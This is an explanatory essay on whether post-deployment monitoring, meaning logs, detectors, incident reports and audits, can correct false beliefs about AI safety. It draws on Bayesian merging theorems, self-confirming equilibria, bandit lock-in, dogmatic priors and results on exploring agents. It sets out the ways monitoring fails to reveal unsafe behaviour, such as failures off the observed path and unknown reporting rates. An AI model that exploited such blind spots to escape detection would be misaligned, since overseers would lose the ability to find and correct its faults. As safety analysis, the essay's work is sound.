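# Can post-deployment monitoring correct confirmed false beliefs about AI system safety?

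## The argument that monitoring corrects errors, and what it assumes

Post-deployment monitoring is the collection of evidence about an AI system in use, through logs, automated detectors, incident reports and audits. Developers and regulators rely on it partly to discover when a system they thought safe is not. Whether it can do that depends on an old problem about learning from experience. A standard example is the chicken in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), whose keeper feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Each feeding confirms the chicken's expectation that the man will bring food, so it has the most evidence for that expectation on the morning it turns out to be false.

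Russell's moral was that the chicken needed a subtler idea of how far nature repeats itself. The keeper might be looking after the chicken for good, or he might be fattening it for the table. In either case food arrives every morning up to the last, so the chicken cannot learn which is true from any number of mornings. It can rule out other possibilities, such as a keeper who turns up only half the time, since the chance of him turning up ten mornings in a row would be about one in a thousand. The chicken therefore has good reason to grow more confident that the keeper feeds it reliably, but not that he means to keep it alive.

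### Two learners

A learner here is whoever holds a belief and updates it. In AI, two kinds of learner can end up like the chicken. One is an AI agent, a program that chooses actions and has beliefs about its environment. For example, a delivery robot might have come to believe that a certain corridor is blocked. The other is a group of people with a belief about an AI system. Its developers, an outside auditor or a regulator might believe, for example, that a medical chatbot is safe for the public.

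The two learners need not make the same errors. If the robot never enters the corridor, it gathers no evidence about what is there, but an engineer reading the robot's logs can immediately see that it avoids the corridor and go to look. Unlike the chicken, both learners influence what they observe. The robot observes only the places it drives to. People decide who may use the chatbot, what to keep in the logs and where to send an auditor, based partly on what they already believe.

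### Updating by odds

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, has a convenient form for two rival hypotheses:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. In symbols, for an observation e:

P(safe | e) / P(unsafe | e) = (P(safe) / P(unsafe)) × (P(e | safe) / P(e | unsafe))

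Suppose a regulator thinks a chatbot is 90% likely to be safe, which is odds of 9:1. Then the chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The regulator thinks a safe system would do this in one month out of a thousand and an unsafe one in one month out of a hundred. The event is ten times more likely if the system is unsafe, so the likelihood ratio for "safe" is one tenth. The odds that the system is safe fall to 9:10, a probability of about 47%. A second such event, if it is independent of the first, lowers the odds to 9:100, or about 8%.

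An observation changes the odds only through the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. Even a rare or alarming event leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable under both. The chicken is as likely to be fed each morning if the keeper is a butcher as if he is a benefactor, so each fed morning multiplies the odds by 1, and a chicken that hatched with odds of 9 to 1 on the benefactor still has 9 to 1 on its last day. When the hypotheses do assign different probabilities to what the learner observes, individual observations may mislead, but the logarithm of the ratio in favour of the true hypothesis is positive on average, so the sum of these logarithms grows over a long run of independent observations.

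### Where people get their observations

People who judge an AI system get their observations from several sources. One is the log, a record that software keeps as the system runs of what users asked, what the system did, and which tools and permissions it had. Developers run automated detectors over this material. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes these detectors as layered. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more expensive ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and other monitors periodically review the accumulated logs.

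An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm. The author may be a user, an employee, a journalist or the person harmed. Some schemes also accept reports of near misses, in which the system nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts them, whereas under the EU AI Act a "serious incident" is one in which the harm has occurred. Human reports are used because automated detectors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share that detectors miss could be quite different for dangerous behaviour by a model, which is a different kind of problem from a fault in a cloud service.

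An audit is a deliberate examination of an AI system or its developer. The auditor chooses what to look at, while someone who reads logs and incident reports has to wait for whatever comes up in ordinary use.

### What a Bayesian comes to know

A theorem underlies the hope that enough observation will correct a learner's errors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved it in 1962, in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. It compares two probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Here, one is the learner's and the other is that of the process generating the data. The theorem's one condition is that the learner must not give probability zero to any event whose true probability is positive. If this holds, then with probability one the learner's forecasts of the entire future, given everything seen so far, approach the true probabilities. The largest gap between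 the two probabilities for any single event, called the total variation distance, shrinks to zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, wrote that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree once they share enough data.

The proof, set out in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, uses a likelihood ratio: the probability of the data so far under the true process, divided by its probability under the learner's model. The ratio rises and falls as observations arrive, but under the theorem's condition it settles at a finite value above zero. New observations then hardly change it, which is possible only if the learner's model and the true process now give those observations nearly the same probability.

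A learner satisfies the condition if it gives the truth some positive weight among its hypotheses. If that weight is 1%, the learner's probability for any event is at least one hundredth of the true probability, so it never assigns zero to something that can happen. A learner that has ruled out the truth lacks this guarantee. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will stay certain after any number of heads, because no likelihood ratio can raise a probability of zero. QuantEcon notes that in such cases merging "can fail completely".

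The theorem also sets no date. QuantEcon simulated two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, one of whom began by expecting heads on 11% of tosses and the other on 89%. After 600 tosses they were about one percentage point apart on the next toss. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future, however, had only come down from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, this coin falls outside the theorem, because an observer who spreads belief smoothly over every possible bias gives zero probability to any exact one. A different theorem guarantees agreement here.)

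A further limit, which matters more for monitoring, is that the learner comes to predict what it will observe given how it behaves, but not necessarily what it would have observed had it acted otherwise. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains the corresponding result for AI agents. The value of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the agent's prior gives the true environment any positive weight, its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the correct figure, whatever that policy is. But the agent does not learn "the value of counterfactual actions that it does not take". If another policy is much better but the agent wrongly thinks it is worse, the agent has no reason to try it and so never finds out.

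Situations that a learner's current behaviour reaches are on-path, and those it never reaches are off-path. A learner can make perfect predictions on-path and still hold a false belief about off-path situations. If that belief keeps the learner on its current path, the belief is self-confirming. The robot may forecast its delivery times to the second and still be wrong about the corridor. The same applies to people's beliefs about AI systems. A developer whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours can learn its complaint rate very precisely without learning what the chatbot would do with access to patients' prescriptions.

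### The argument for monitoring and its premises

The practical case for monitoring starts from the limits of testing. Sidhu and colleagues point out that before release, evaluators can look for the failures they anticipate, under controlled conditions, while real use brings attacks, behaviours and purposes that nobody anticipated. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly argues that AI systems vary unpredictably once deployed, which makes monitoring "a crucial practice" for adopting them with confidence. Monitoring is also an ordinary part of risk management. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that most risk management standards treat monitoring and review as an activity that cuts across all stages, from planning to mitigation.

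Together with the theorem, this gives an argument that people will correct their false beliefs about safety. Deployment produces observations, people update on them by Bayes' rule, and the odds eventually favour the truth. The argument needs six premises to show that this process leads to a correct belief about safety, and does so soon enough to be useful.

1. Use reaches the situations in which the hypotheses differ. If a safe system and an unsafe one would behave identically in every task that users set, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not move. More time is no help, and the result can be lock-in, a false belief that persists, with positive probability, however long the learner goes on observing under its current policy. For an AI agent, the premise is that its actions take it to places where its world models disagree, a world model being a hypothesis about how actions lead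 to outcomes.

2. The truth is among the hypotheses that the learner considers. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the hypotheses on the list and cannot add one. A developer may weigh "the chatbot is reliable" against "the chatbot gets doses wrong" without ever having thought of "the chatbot flatters patients into stopping treatment". Evidence of flattery will then go to the credit of whichever listed hypothesis fits it less badly. A learner in this position, whether a person or an AI agent, is misspecified.

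3. Someone notices contrary evidence and counts it against the right belief. A dangerous answer in a log changes nobody's odds until a person or a detector recognises it as dangerous. The people responsible must then count it against their belief that the system is safe. They could instead conclude that the patient phrased the question oddly, or that one component had a bug, and keep their opinion of the system intact.

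4. Failures enter the record at a known rate and in sufficient number. The reporting rate is the share of failures that reach the people who judge safety. Twelve reports in a year are what one would expect from a system that failed 12 times if every failure led to a report, and equally from a system that failed 1,200 times if one failure in a hundred did. People who do not know the rate cannot work out the likelihood ratio of twelve reports, or of none. The number matters too, because a handful of weakly informative reports leaves the odds close to where they began.

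5. The system's own effects do not manufacture agreement with the belief. Suppose that an AI system forecasts that a product will not sell, the shop moves it to a back shelf on the strength of the forecast, and it does not sell. The sales record now matches the forecast, and would have matched it even if customers had wanted the product. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins is no safeguard here, since the sales that the shop goes on to observe are just what the system predicted.

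6. Correction comes before irreversible harm. Convergence in the long run is compatible with any amount of damage on the way. The chicken did in the end receive an observation with an enormous likelihood ratio, at a moment when it could do nothing with it. For AI agents the formal counterpart is what Leike calls a trap, a part of the environment from which the agent cannot recover. People who judge AI systems face traps of their own: a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back after the first bad report.

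## Beliefs that the learner's own actions never test

The first premise of the argument for monitoring is that use of the system will include situations in which the rival hypotheses make different predictions. Whether it does depends partly on the learner, whose beliefs may give it good reason to avoid those situations. Economists worked out the consequences while studying what people who play the same game repeatedly learn about one another.

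### Self-confirming equilibrium

A strategy in a game is a complete plan, covering what the player would do in every situation that could arise. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies that the others actually have. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, proposed a weaker concept with two conditions:

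1. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play.
2. Those beliefs are correct in every situation that actual play reaches.

A Nash equilibrium requires the second condition to hold everywhere, including in situations that never come up. That is a lot to ask of players who learn from experience, since experience only covers what happens on-path. In a self-confirming equilibrium they can be wrong about anything off-path, and however often they repeat the game, nobody sees a move that contradicts what they believe. (A learner whose world models are all wrong may not even be right on-path. The corresponding concept for that case is the Berk–Nash equilibrium.)

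One of the players can be nature, which stands for chance and the rest of the environment. The delivery robot that avoids a corridor is playing against nature, and going around is its best response given its belief that the corridor is blocked.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example from monetary policy. A policy maker chooses high or low inflation, and consumers' responses lead to high or low unemployment. The policy maker values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. Unemployment will be low under either policy, so low inflation would earn 3 and high inflation earns 2. (The article gives the payoff for high inflation as 1, apparently by a slip.) But the policy maker believes that low inflation causes high unemployment and therefore expects it to earn only 1, so they choose high inflation. Unemployment is then low, as the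 policy maker expected, and the data continue to match their beliefs about high inflation.

Occasional variation in what people do may not be enough to correct their false beliefs. In another example, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors. Now and then one country refuses, the investor moves everything to the other, and the agency concludes that refusing is ruinous. If both countries refused, the investor would have no reason to leave either, and each country would have a welfare of 4, compared with 3.3 under monopoly. The occasional refusals are good evidence of what happens when one country refuses alone, but they mislead the agency about what would happen if both did.

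Experiments with real players provide some evidence of the same thing. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish between losses that a player could recognise from past play and losses that the player could discover only by trying something else. In the experiments they review, proposers' losses of the second kind were three to five times as large as the losses that responders knowingly took by rejecting ungenerous offers. However, subjects usually play only about ten rounds, which is too few to tell a lasting false belief from one that more practice would have removed.

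### The river and the lightning

A patient person has a reason to try an action that looks bad today, because what they learn from it may be useful for years. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2003) used the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian collection of laws, to study which false beliefs could survive among people who are patient, reason correctly and experiment whenever it is worthwhile. Under the code's second law, a man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, the authorities put the accuser to death and the accused man took the accuser's house.

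The law apparently relied on a false belief that guilt raises a man's chance of drowning. If the authorities could get people to believe that, it is unclear why they needed a river, an accuser and a trial. The authorities could have taught that lightning strikes criminals. Anyone who believed this would be just as afraid to commit a crime, and the system would cost nothing to run.

The belief that criminals are more likely to be struck by lightning would not last, because young people would test it. Suppose everyone grows up believing it. Patient young adults have long lives ahead of them, so they commit a few crimes to see what happens. Most find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and they keep committing crimes.

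Under the river law, young people also try out crime. Witnesses accuse them, they go into the river, and they learn, correctly, that crime leaves them worse off. The superstition concerns a different action, accusing someone innocent. Suppose that half of those who leap in drown, whether or not they are guilty. Honest and dishonest accusers then face the same 50% chance of execution, but the dishonest one also gains whatever he wanted from the lie, so lying is the better choice. But a witness who believes that the innocent always survive expects to be executed if he lies. He could find out otherwise only by making a false accusation, which he can do only after a crime, and crime is rare in this society. Even if he learned that lying was no riskier than telling the truth, he might never have another chance to lie. A patient and rational witness therefore tells the truth, and the superstition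 persists.

Committing a crime is one step off the path of ordinary behaviour, and accusing an innocent person after a crime is two. *Superstition and Rational Learning* proves that false beliefs two or more steps off-path can persist even in the limit where players live very long and care greatly about the future. The proof covers games in which each player moves at most once in a round, and it needs suitable starting beliefs, so it shows only that such superstitions can last. It also requires that opportunities to accuse an innocent person be rare. If enough crimes happen for other reasons, witnesses get enough chances to discover the truth. Anyone who can create his own opportunities, such as a husband who murders his wife and blames a stranger, also discovers it.

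People who judge AI systems may hold untested beliefs about backup safeguards. A hospital might believe that its pharmacist would notice wrong dosing advice from its chatbot if the chatbot's filter failed to block it. Daily use tests that belief only when the filter fails, so the better the filter is, the longer the hospital can go on being wrong about the pharmacist.

### Giving up on the better option

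In these examples the learner begins with the false belief. A learner can also begin with an open mind and acquire a self-confirming belief from a few unlucky observations. The usual model is a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs and sees only the result of the option it chose.

Suppose that option A succeeds with a known probability of 0.5. Option B succeeds with probability 0.7, but the learner does not know this and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures with B, its estimate of B's success rate is

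(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The learner's estimate of B is at least 0.5 as long as failures do not outnumber successes. The learner is short-sighted, meaning it cares only about the next result, so it tries B while the estimate is at least 0.5 and switches to A once failures outnumber successes. Results from A give no information about B, so the estimate never changes again and the learner never returns to B.

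To find the probability of this, let h be the chance that failures at some point get one ahead of successes. With probability 0.3 the first try fails, and it has already happened. With probability 0.7 the first try succeeds, and failures then have to gain two, one at a time, each with probability h. Therefore

h = 0.3 + 0.7h²

The two solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7. B succeeds more often than it fails, so a learner that keeps trying it may well never fall behind. The correct solution is therefore 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

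Most of this risk comes at the start. Of all learners, 30% give up on B after the first try and another 6% after one success followed by two failures. A learner that quits after its first try will always estimate B's success rate at one third, less than half the true figure. Its reasoning is sound, because one failure is evidence against B and the learner gave it the right weight. An AI agent or a person who chooses in this way can become locked in to the same false belief.

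Patience lowers the risk of abandoning B but doesn't eliminate it. A learner that cares about later results should give B more chances, since it can use a better option in many later rounds. Fudenberg and Levine give approximate rules for when such a learner should stop trying B. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, a learner with a uniform prior gives up when failures outnumber successes by two, and in this example the chance of abandoning B falls to (0.3/0.7)², about 18%. If each round counts for only half as much as the one before, the learner gives up when failures lead by one, like the short-sighted learner.

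Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a seller who does not know how demand depends on price, and who can choose from a finite set of prices, may never learn what demand is like, even if he follows the best possible policy for weighing future profits against present ones. Economists call this incomplete learning. A pessimistic starting belief makes it more likely. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's simulations, a new policy succeeded 75% of the time, but the player began by expecting 25%, with about as much confidence as four observations would justify. Even when the player valued each round at 90% of the previous one, the player never tried the new policy.

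Some bandit learners find the best option without deliberately exploring. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, gave an exact condition for when this happens with learners that always choose whatever looks best on the data so far. They assumed that the learner considers a finite list of models of the payoffs, including the true one. The condition is that the list contains no decoy, their term for a false model that gets one inferior option's payoff exactly right and rates that option as the best. In the example above, "A succeeds half the time and B 30% of the time" is a decoy, because it is right about A. If the list contains a decoy, and the learner starts with one observation of each option, there is some chance that it will choose the option the decoy rates best for ever. If there is no decoy, the learner's total loss grows only with the logarithm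 of time.

Knowing how the options' payoffs are related can remove the decoys. If the learner knew that the two success rates added up to 1.2, it could infer B's rate of 0.7 from seeing A succeed half the time. Changing circumstances can also help by making different options look best at different times, but this works reliably only when payoffs depend on circumstances in a simple way. Slivkins and colleagues found that the learner could get stuck permanently in most of the ordinary bandit problems they considered, though they add that the probability of this may be very small.

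Groups can also hold false beliefs that they never test. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies people who each choose once and leave a review for those who come after. Nobody has a reason to try an option that looks worse just to inform strangers, so the group can settle on an inferior option.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that a group can give up on the better option too soon even when each person makes several choices and so has a reason to experiment. For example, somebody who asks an AI system for five drafts of a letter and keeps the best has good reason to vary the request. The paper uses a mathematical model, with users of AI as one of its motivating cases, and assumes that each attempt takes a little effort and that everyone can see all earlier results. In this model, the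 group has a positive probability of giving up too soon however many choices each person makes, as long as the number is fixed. Here the users hold the false belief, which is about the best way of working with the AI system.

### Inspections that do not seem worth the cost

A bandit learner that gets stuck is too pessimistic about the option it has stopped taking. If that option is an inspection, a belief that is too optimistic can also persist, because the learner no longer makes the observations that could correct it.

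Suppose a hospital uses a medical chatbot and could pay a pharmacist $1,000 to check a sample of its dosing advice. The check would reveal any systematic fault. An undetected fault costs $50,000 a month, mostly through harm to patients who are then treated at other clinics, so the hospital does not connect the harm with the chatbot. The hospital thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault. Its expected loss this month from not checking is therefore 0.01 × $50,000 = $500, which is less than the price of the check, so it does not check.

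A month with a faulty chatbot looks the same to the hospital as a month with a sound one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the hospital's estimated probability of a fault stays at 1%, and the same calculation gives the same answer the next month. If there is a fault, the hospital can remain 99% confident that there is none for as long as it uses the chatbot.

The inspection pays for itself once the probability of a fault exceeds 2%. A hospital that put it at 3% would inspect and find out whether there was a fault, while one that put it at 1% would not inspect. A difference of two percentage points in their initial beliefs can therefore leave the more worried hospital better informed.

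The hospital in this example is short-sighted because it ignores that one check could end a fault that would otherwise continue for years. If it took this into account, it would expect to save 0.5 every month and recover the cost of the check after two months. A check can also be worthwhile for a group of hospitals even when it doesn't seem worthwhile to any one of them. If a hundred hospitals use the same chatbot and any fault affects them all, a single check could save them an expected total of 50 a month. But each hospital, considering only its own share, compares a saving of 0.5 with a cost of 1 and may leave the check to the others.

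### The dogmatic prior

Looking further ahead would help both the hospital and the bandit learner, but it does not help an AI agent that Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer could run exactly. AIXI gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over its whole future. This version can hold a false belief that it will never test, even if the real environment is one of those it considers possible.

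Rewards range from 0 to 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is an average of future rewards.

1. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out, however poor. Call it π.
2. Take an ordinary prior over environments. Call the resulting mixture of their predictions ξ.
3. Define a feared environment, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
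4. Give the agent a new prior that combines the two, with weights of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small positive number. As shares of the total, these come to 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). If ε is 0.01, they are about 99% and 1%.

While the agent follows π, the feared environment and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to every observation. The likelihood ratio is 1 at each step, so the posterior weight of the feared environment stays at 1/(1+ε), or 99%, however long the agent lives. If the agent deviated even once and continued to receive rewards, it would discover that it had been wrong. But it believes that deviating has a 99% chance of ending all future reward and a 1% chance of yielding at most 1, so it values deviating at no more than ε/(1+ε), slightly less than 0.01. It values following π at whatever the ordinary mixture predicts. As long as that value is above 0.01, the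 agent expects to do best by following π, and it will deviate only when it expects almost no reward from continuing.

The agent can stick to a very bad policy. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it keeps getting only every third digit right, while random guessing would get half right. In a bandit problem, it can stay forever with any option that gives some reward. The result extends to other Bayesian agents. One exception they mention is an agent that looks further ahead as time goes on and considers only environments in which it can always recover from a mistake, which excludes hell, since nothing leads out of it.

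The prior seems contrived, since it is hard to imagine anyone building an agent that is 99% sure of eternal punishment for leaving an arbitrary routine. Leike and Hutter agree that priors like this one should count as "unnatural", but reply that nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural prior that would exclude them. AIXI's prior usually gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe, but the length of the program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the feared environment has a very short description. One researcher tried to single out natural languages by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the method gives no answer. Another proposal is to accept only languages that short programs can translate to and from some standard language. Somebody would still have to choose the standard, and the dogmatic prior is not very far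 from an ordinary one by this measure. With ε at 0.01, translating from the ordinary language into the dogmatic one takes at most 7 extra bits. Translating back takes little more than a description of the ordinary language, the policy and the number ε.

The choice of language matters much less for an agent that only predicts, and changes its number of mistakes by at most a constant. Such an agent keeps receiving data whatever it believes. When an agent acts, its prior influences its actions, and so can determine which data it never receives.

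The reply shows that theory alone does not rule out dogmatic priors, but it does not show that real AI agents have them. Agents in use today get their expectations from training, and experiments are needed to find out whether they expect harm from untried actions without good reason. The people responsible for an agent can also test the actions it avoids, as the engineer does by going to look at the robot's corridor.

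### False beliefs that lead to action

In all of these cases the false belief persists because it keeps the learner from doing something. A false belief that prompts an action can be expensive, but it is much easier to correct, because the action can produce evidence against it. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a dictator who taxes peasants' corn. She takes one unit of a harvest of four in peacetime and all four in wartime. An econometrician notices that high taxes bring in four times as much revenue and recommends them for every year. When the peasants learn of the new policy, they stop planting. Revenue falls to zero, and the dictator finds out that the advice was wrong. The economist Robert Lucas had warned of this kind of error, in which a relationship that held under one policy fails to hold under another.

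The bandit example has the same asymmetry. Suppose that option B succeeds only 40% of the time, so the learner, who again starts by trying it, is too optimistic. Failures are certain to outnumber successes eventually, after five tries on average, and the learner then gives B up. By contrast, the learner who underrated B had a 43% chance of never discovering the mistake.

This asymmetry is partly reassuring for people who judge AI systems. If developers or regulators wrongly believe a system is dangerous, they may keep it off the market, and then they won't see from its use that they were wrong. If they wrongly believe it is safe, they release it, let more people use it and give it more permissions, and each step makes them more likely to see it fail.

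Correction of this kind may still come late. In one simulation by Fudenberg and Levine, the player expected a new policy to succeed 60% of the time, but it succeeded only 40% of the time. Each round counted 90% as much as the one before. The player eventually abandoned the new policy but, with rounds weighted this way, spent only 39% of the time on the better one. When the new policy succeeded just 5% of the time, that share rose to 71% because the evidence against the new policy built up faster. A system that fails often and obviously should lose people's trust sooner than one that is moderately worse than they think.

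A false belief in safety can therefore persist in this way only if the use it leads to does not reveal the failures. The failures may be off-path, as when the chatbot would fail under a kind of manipulation that no user has tried, or when the pharmacist behind the filter is not really checking.

The failures may also occur in ordinary use without the people who judge safety seeing them. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (2015) deals with players who cannot tell some outcomes of a game apart. Such players can also be wrong about what happens in the situations they actually encounter. The hospital was in this position because its chatbot was giving patients the wrong doses every month, but the harm showed up only in other clinics' records.

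## Exploration as a remedy, and its cost

A learner that has stopped taking an action can correct its beliefs about that action by exploring, which means taking an action to learn from the result even though another looks better now. Suppose the bandit learner that gave up on the better option B after one failure had instead kept trying B on one step in a hundred. A hundred such tries would yield about 70 successes, and B would look better than A well before then. If a learner never stops exploring and one of its hypotheses is true, it keeps making observations to which its hypotheses assign different probabilities, so the odds eventually favour the true one.

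### When an agent stops looking

An AI agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers possible, it eventually does as well as anything could from its current position. In symbols, for a history h of everything up to step t:

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as t → ∞

Here V^π is the value of the agent's own policy in the real environment, and V\* is the highest value any policy could have there. If a false belief keeps an agent on an inferior option forever, the gap between V^π and V\* does not close.

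Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position, because no stronger guarantee is possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two actions, one leading to the highest reward forever and the other to none, with nothing to indicate which is which. An agent that chooses wrongly can never catch up with one that chose rightly, but it is still asymptotically optimal because nothing it could do from there would earn more.

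An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward may not be asymptotically optimal, even if it gives the truth some probability. The delivery robot can illustrate this, in an example adapted from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). Going around the corridor earns 1/2 each time. Going through it earns 1 if someone has cleared it and 0 if it is still blocked, and once clear it stays clear. The robot gives probability 1/2 to nobody ever clearing the corridor. It gives probability 1/4 to the corridor being clear at step 0, 1/12 to someone clearing it at step 1, 1/24 to step 2, and so on, which adds up to the other half. Each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and values are weighted averages of the rewards, so going around for ever is worth 0.5.

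At step 0 the robot could look into the corridor once and go around from then on if it is blocked. That plan is worth

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so looking is better than not looking. Suppose that the corridor is blocked, and that the robot looks again at step 100 and finds it still blocked. The probability that nobody will ever clear it has now risen to 102/103, and another look is worth at most

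102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. While the robot goes around, it learns nothing about the corridor, so the calculation stays the same and it never looks again. By the same arithmetic, any unsuccessful look at step 9 or later is the robot's last. If someone clears the corridor after that, the robot will earn half of what it could for as long as it runs, although it had allowed for that date from the start.

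Laurent Orseau proved that every Bayesian reward maximiser has this problem if its hypotheses include all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* restates his theorem and calls the problem the "good enough effect", as he did. At some point the agent settles on its current strategy because it expects more exploration to lose more reward than it gains. Whatever the prior, there is an environment in which the agent's value then stays 1/2 below the best possible. The problem can therefore arise with an ordinary prior, without the strange fear of leaving a routine that the dogmatic prior gave the agent. The robot's decision not to look again is also reasonable given what it knows.

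An agent that must do well in every such environment can never stop exploring, because the environment may change after it stops. Each period of exploration must also be long enough to reach rewards that are several steps away.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a way of exploring that Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandit problems. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a version for agents in almost any environment:

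1. The agent draws one world model at random, giving each model a chance equal to its current probability.
2. It follows the policy that would be best if that model were true, for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about.
3. It updates its beliefs on what happened and draws again.

In the bandit example, the short-sighted learner never went back to B after one failure. After the same failure, a learner that uses Thompson sampling and has the same uniform prior assigns probability 1/4 to B's success rate being above 0.5, so it tries B with probability 1/4 on the next step. After three failures and no successes, that probability would be 1/16. It stays at 1/16 while the learner uses A, so the learner eventually tries B again.

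*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* informally explains why this works more generally. When the agent acts on a world model that is too optimistic, the rewards are lower than predicted and the model loses probability. Models that are too pessimistic are harder to eliminate, because acting on them may never produce evidence against them. But the true model always keeps some probability, so the agent occasionally draws it, or a similar model, and acts on it. The rewards are then higher than the pessimistic models predicted, and those models lose probability too.

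Leike and colleagues proved that if the true environment is among those the agent considers possible, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero, though they could not say how fast. The agent therefore cannot get stuck permanently on an inferior policy, but it may never stop making serious mistakes. In one of their examples, it repeats the same wasteful excursion infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

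They also proved that the agent's average regret per step goes to zero if the environment always lets it recover from its mistakes, under mild conditions on how it discounts the future. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the beginning.

### Trying the fatal action

In many environments, an agent cannot recover from certain mistakes. Suppose an agent has ten actions, one of which destroys it, and it chooses an action at random on 1% of steps. The risk at each step is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the chance of surviving n steps is 0.999ⁿ. The chance that the agent has destroyed itself is 63% by step 1,000 and more than 99% by step 5,000.

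Exploring less over time lowers the risk but brings lock-in back. If the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t², it will explore only about 1.6 times on average, even if it runs forever. It then has an 84% chance of never choosing the fatal action at random, and the same chance of never randomly choosing any other given action, including one that might have doubled its reward. If it explores with probability 1/t instead, it is certain to try both eventually, unless it tries the fatal one first.

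More intelligent exploration does not avoid the problem. Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried one only finitely many times and then stopped. There is a possible environment that would have looked exactly the same so far, but in which one more try brings the highest reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop. This is the opposite of the agent with the dogmatic prior, which never left its routine because it wrongly expected disaster if it did. If a course of action destroys the exploring agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

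The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. Under this assumption, the agent will be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer comes across recognisable opportunities to be destroyed. Incapacitation need not be bad. An agent whose keepers had removed every danger would meet the definition, and Cohen and colleagues say that the word would not suit a chess program. But they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to reach any fatal state would usually mean a great loss of ability.

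The proof covers agents whose gap closes either with certainty or on average over time. Cohen and colleagues put Thompson sampling in the second group, although Leike and colleagues had left open whether it belongs there. Leike and colleagues had also warned that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore all the traps "because they might contain hidden treasure".

The conflict comes from requiring success in every computable environment, a standard people don't hold themselves to. One of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that flying was possible and much better than walking. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian agent that stops exploring is behaving reasonably, even if this leaves some of its beliefs untested.

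People who judge AI systems face the same choice about steps that they cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Caution favours the familiar

An agent could respond to these dangers by avoiding whatever it is unsure about. That would protect it from some disasters but also make lock-in more likely. The agent knows the risks of actions it takes every day but not of those it has never tried, so it would mainly avoid the untried ones.

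Suppose an agent's routine earns an average reward of 0.5. The agent has followed it for so long that both of the world models it still takes seriously predict this figure. For an untried action, one model predicts 0.8 and the other 0.3, and the agent thinks the two models equally likely. The action's expected reward is 0.55, so an agent that maximises expected reward tries it and finds out which model is right. An agent that judges each action by its worst case compares 0.3 with 0.5 and keeps to the routine.

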